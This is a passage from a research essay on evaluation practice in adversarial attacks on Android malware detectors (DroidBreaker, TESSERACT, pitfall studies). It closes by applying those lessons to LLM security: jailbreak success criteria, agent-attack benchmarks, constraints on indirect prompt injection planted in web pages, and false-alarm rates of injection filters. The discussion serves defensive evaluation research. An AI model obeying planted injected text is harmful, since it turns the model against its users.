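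They rethought what the attacker may do but kept earlier assumptions about what the attacker knows. They state that their threat model for attacker knowledge is "the same as in related work", and they reproduce Biggio and Roli's scheme of perfect, limited and zero knowledge. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle to justify choosing perfect knowledge. Researchers can evidently change one part of a threat model while inheriting another, and here the inherited part made the test stronger.

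### Apps that installed but did not work

Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started their altered apps on an emulator, but acknowledged that this was only a basic check. Several years later, *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) ran the published code on 100 malicious apps. The code produced four apps that evaded DREBIN and none that evaded Sec-SVM.

After they repaired one incompatibility, the attack succeeded every time and all the apps installed, but when they tried to run 50 of them, none worked. After a second repair, all 50 ran without crashing, and 32 still behaved like the original malware according to the results table (the text gives 38). Changes in Android and its tools since the original experiments may explain some of these failures, because the attack was very sensitive to software versions.

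The attack also had more side effects than its designers had estimated. They expected it to change an average of 5.0 features against DREBIN, but it changed 20.7 because the code-analysis tool added supporting code.

Scano and colleagues compared ten earlier attacks on Android detectors. Researchers had checked that the altered apps could be repackaged in all ten cases, but had checked nothing else in two of them. They had never compared what the original and altered apps did while running. Scano and colleagues did so on a real phone by recording each app's calls to system functions. The apps they tested from an attack called ADE all installed properly, but only 8 of 50 still behaved like the originals.

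This check can change a headline result. Another attack, AdvDroidZero, evaded DREBIN 84% of the time, but its estimated success rate fell to 48% after allowing for apps that no longer worked properly.

Scano and colleagues had an interest in finding faults in other attacks because they were promoting their own, which left 46 of 50 apps working. But anyone could see that an app had crashed without accepting their idea of a realistic attacker.

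They also rejected two of the four constraints as strict requirements. They argued that malware that only has to get past a detector doesn't need to look normal to a human analyst, citing a similar argument about images by Gilmer and colleagues. They pointed out that no machine-learning malware detector yet used the clean-up steps that attacks were supposed to survive. Later researchers thus challenged the reformed threat model too, rather than simply copying it.

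### Detectors that trained on the future

Malware researchers were also changing the data they used to test detectors. They had commonly mixed apps from several years and split them at random into training and test sets, so a detector could be trained on malware from 2016 and tested on malware from 2014. Malware comes in families, and a detector trained on one member can often recognise the others, which makes such a test easier than real use, where new families keep appearing.

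*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) proposed three rules for testing malware detectors. All training apps must be older than all test apps. Harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, or the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. And the test set must contain a realistic share of malware, which the paper puts at about 10% for Android.

The third rule matters because researchers often report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that are flagged):

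F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector that catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps can score higher on one test than another without being any better. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 90 malicious and 45 harmless ones, for an F1 score of 0.77. If 900 are malicious, it flags 810 malicious and 5 harmless ones, and the score rises to 0.94 because the test contains fewer harmless apps for it to wrongly flag.

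Pendlebury and colleagues applied the rules to 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, training on the first year and testing on the other two. DREBIN's F1 score was 0.91 with a random split and 0.58 with a time-ordered one. For MaMaDroid, a newer detector, the scores were 0.83 and 0.32. MaMaDroid scored 0.97 with a random split and 90% malware, which is close to the setting behind its best published result.

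The ranking of the three detectors also changed in the time-ordered test. MaMaDroid had the best published score but came last. A neural network did best over the two years, although DREBIN led for the first few months.

Pendlebury and colleagues included their own earlier papers among those with unrealistic tests. They said such tests were so common because many researchers didn't know about the problem, and because performance that changes over time is hard to compare using a single score. The second reason resembles lock-in, since researchers kept a poor test partly because it produced comparable numbers. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed a new single number, essentially the average monthly score, and released software that enforces their rules for realistic testing.

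Fabio Pierazzi and Feargus Pendlebury helped write these rules, but they split the data at random rather than by time in their attack on DREBIN and Sec-SVM. They explained that with a time-ordered test, they couldn't have told whether malware escaped detection because of their changes or because it was new. The time-ordering rule was designed for measuring how well detectors work in practice, and their experiment measured something else, so they had a good reason not to follow it.

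### Thirty papers and ten pitfalls

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for similar problems across the field. They chose 30 papers published at four leading security conferences over the previous ten years and checked each for ten pitfalls. Two reviewers read each paper, and their agreement was high (0.83, where 1 is perfect).

Every paper in the sample had at least three pitfalls. In 90% of them, the data did not properly represent the real problem, and in 73% the detector learned from information it would not have in practice, such as future data. These figures include partial cases. More than half the papers had an inappropriate threat model, meaning here that the researchers did not properly consider attacks on the machine-learning system itself. Researchers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls found in their papers. The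 sample was not random, so the percentages may not hold for the field as a whole.

Arp and colleagues also asked 135 researchers behind the papers for their views. All 49 who replied agreed that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls. On average, they agreed with 63% of the findings.

Researchers often get harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores, which can make a classifier look better than it is. Arp and colleagues trained a classifier on DREBIN's features using 10,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious apps collected this way, and it found 96.4% of the malware. When all the apps came from Google Play, it found only 84.6%. In the mixed-store data, Google Play's web address was one of the five features that best identified harmless apps, so the classifier had partly learned which store an app came from. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so reporting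 accuracy alone would have hidden most of the problem.

Daniel Arp had also led the work on DREBIN, so this was another case of researchers criticising a test they had helped make popular. The later study *Chasing Shadows* looked for similar faults in papers on LLMs.

### How far the changes have spread

Most recent malware papers at least define an attack in terms of working programs. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) says that researchers generally attack malware detectors in the problem space. *Tarallo* (2025) builds on the definitions by Pierazzi and colleagues and counts an attack as successful only if the program keeps its original function. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) and *PhantomCall* (2026) set similar conditions for Windows programs.

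The apps that installed but didn't work show that a definition doesn't guarantee a good test. Feature-space methods also remain in use. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) describes attacks as changes to features within set bounds and uses an approximate method to turn the changed features back into a program.

Defences have changed more slowly than attacks. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that most researchers still trained detectors to resist changes to their input features, or ignored what a real program can do. Tsingenopoulos's team instead trained part of a commercial antivirus product on changes that working programs can produce, and the attack success rate fell from about 100% to about 0% after a few rounds. This result covers only the changes the team had listed, and they warn that training against one kind of change can make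 a detector weaker against others.

It is less clear how widely time-ordered testing has spread. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the 2018 paper, still describes tests with unrealistic dates and proportions of malware as common, and urges researchers to adopt its rules. Scano and colleagues followed the rule on time by using two datasets in which the test apps were newer than the training apps. But the newest apps were from 2018 in one dataset and 2022 in the other, and one of their main targets was DREBIN, a detector from 2014. Nobody appears to have counted how many malware papers now use time-ordered tests or check that altered programs still work.

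### Why malware research changed differently

Malware researchers gave up a fixed limit on the number of changes more readily than image researchers gave up 8/255, most likely because they had a better requirement to replace it and, unlike image researchers, could check it directly by running the altered program. This check takes work, so Scano and colleagues, who ran each app for four minutes, tested only 50 apps per attack. Earlier researchers had often checked only whether an app installed, which is a quicker but weaker test.

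Expert reviewers may have helped change these assumptions. Pierazzi and colleagues thank Nicolas Papernot, who guided their paper's final revision for the conference and had co-written the 2016 attack with the 20-feature limit. They also thank Battista Biggio, who later worked on *DroidBreaker*, and Konrad Rieck, who worked on both DREBIN and the study of ten pitfalls. So people who knew the older conventions well helped improve the newer work. The acknowledgments don't show that reviewers demanded the change, but malware papers were probably more likely than image papers to reach a specialist. Pierazzi and colleagues counted only about 40 papers on malware among more than 1,600 on attacks against machine learning.

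Shared data and code had a clearer influence. Pendlebury and colleagues chose Android because the public AndroZoo collection held millions of dated apps, and they needed the dates to put the apps in order. Shared code also let Scano and colleagues discover that earlier attacks produced broken apps. But code was available for only five of the ten attacks they compared, and none of the ten research teams had released the code for checking that apps still worked.

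### What has a counterpart in LLM security

In tests of agents, software can check whether the agent sent the email or moved the money, much as malware researchers can run an altered program to see what it does. In both cases, it matters how much the check covers. Agent Security Bench counts any use of an attacker's tool as a success, which is much like counting any altered app that installs.

Jailbreak researchers can make this kind of check only for some requests. They can run code in a sealed environment to see whether it works, but they can't safely follow instructions for making a weapon. They can still avoid counting useless replies as successful attacks. A reply that merely translates the request back into English, for example, helps the attacker no more than malware that no longer runs.

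The four constraints also fit indirect prompt injection quite well. Researchers could state which parts of a page or email the attacker can write, whether the document must still contain the information the user needs, whether a person would notice the planted text, and whether that text survives the software that converts the page for the model. This conversion can determine the result, as Khodayari and colleagues found when they gave models web pages with the page structure intact.

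Time-ordered tests would suit filters that learn from known jailbreaks and injections. Researchers could train a filter on attacks published before a certain date and test it on later ones to see how it handles unfamiliar attacks. The test set would also need a realistic share of harmless text. Arp and colleagues describe a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. If there are 100 harmless inputs for every attack, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. Most companies' agents probably read far more than 100 harmless documents for each malicious one, so most alarms from a filter with those rates would be false.
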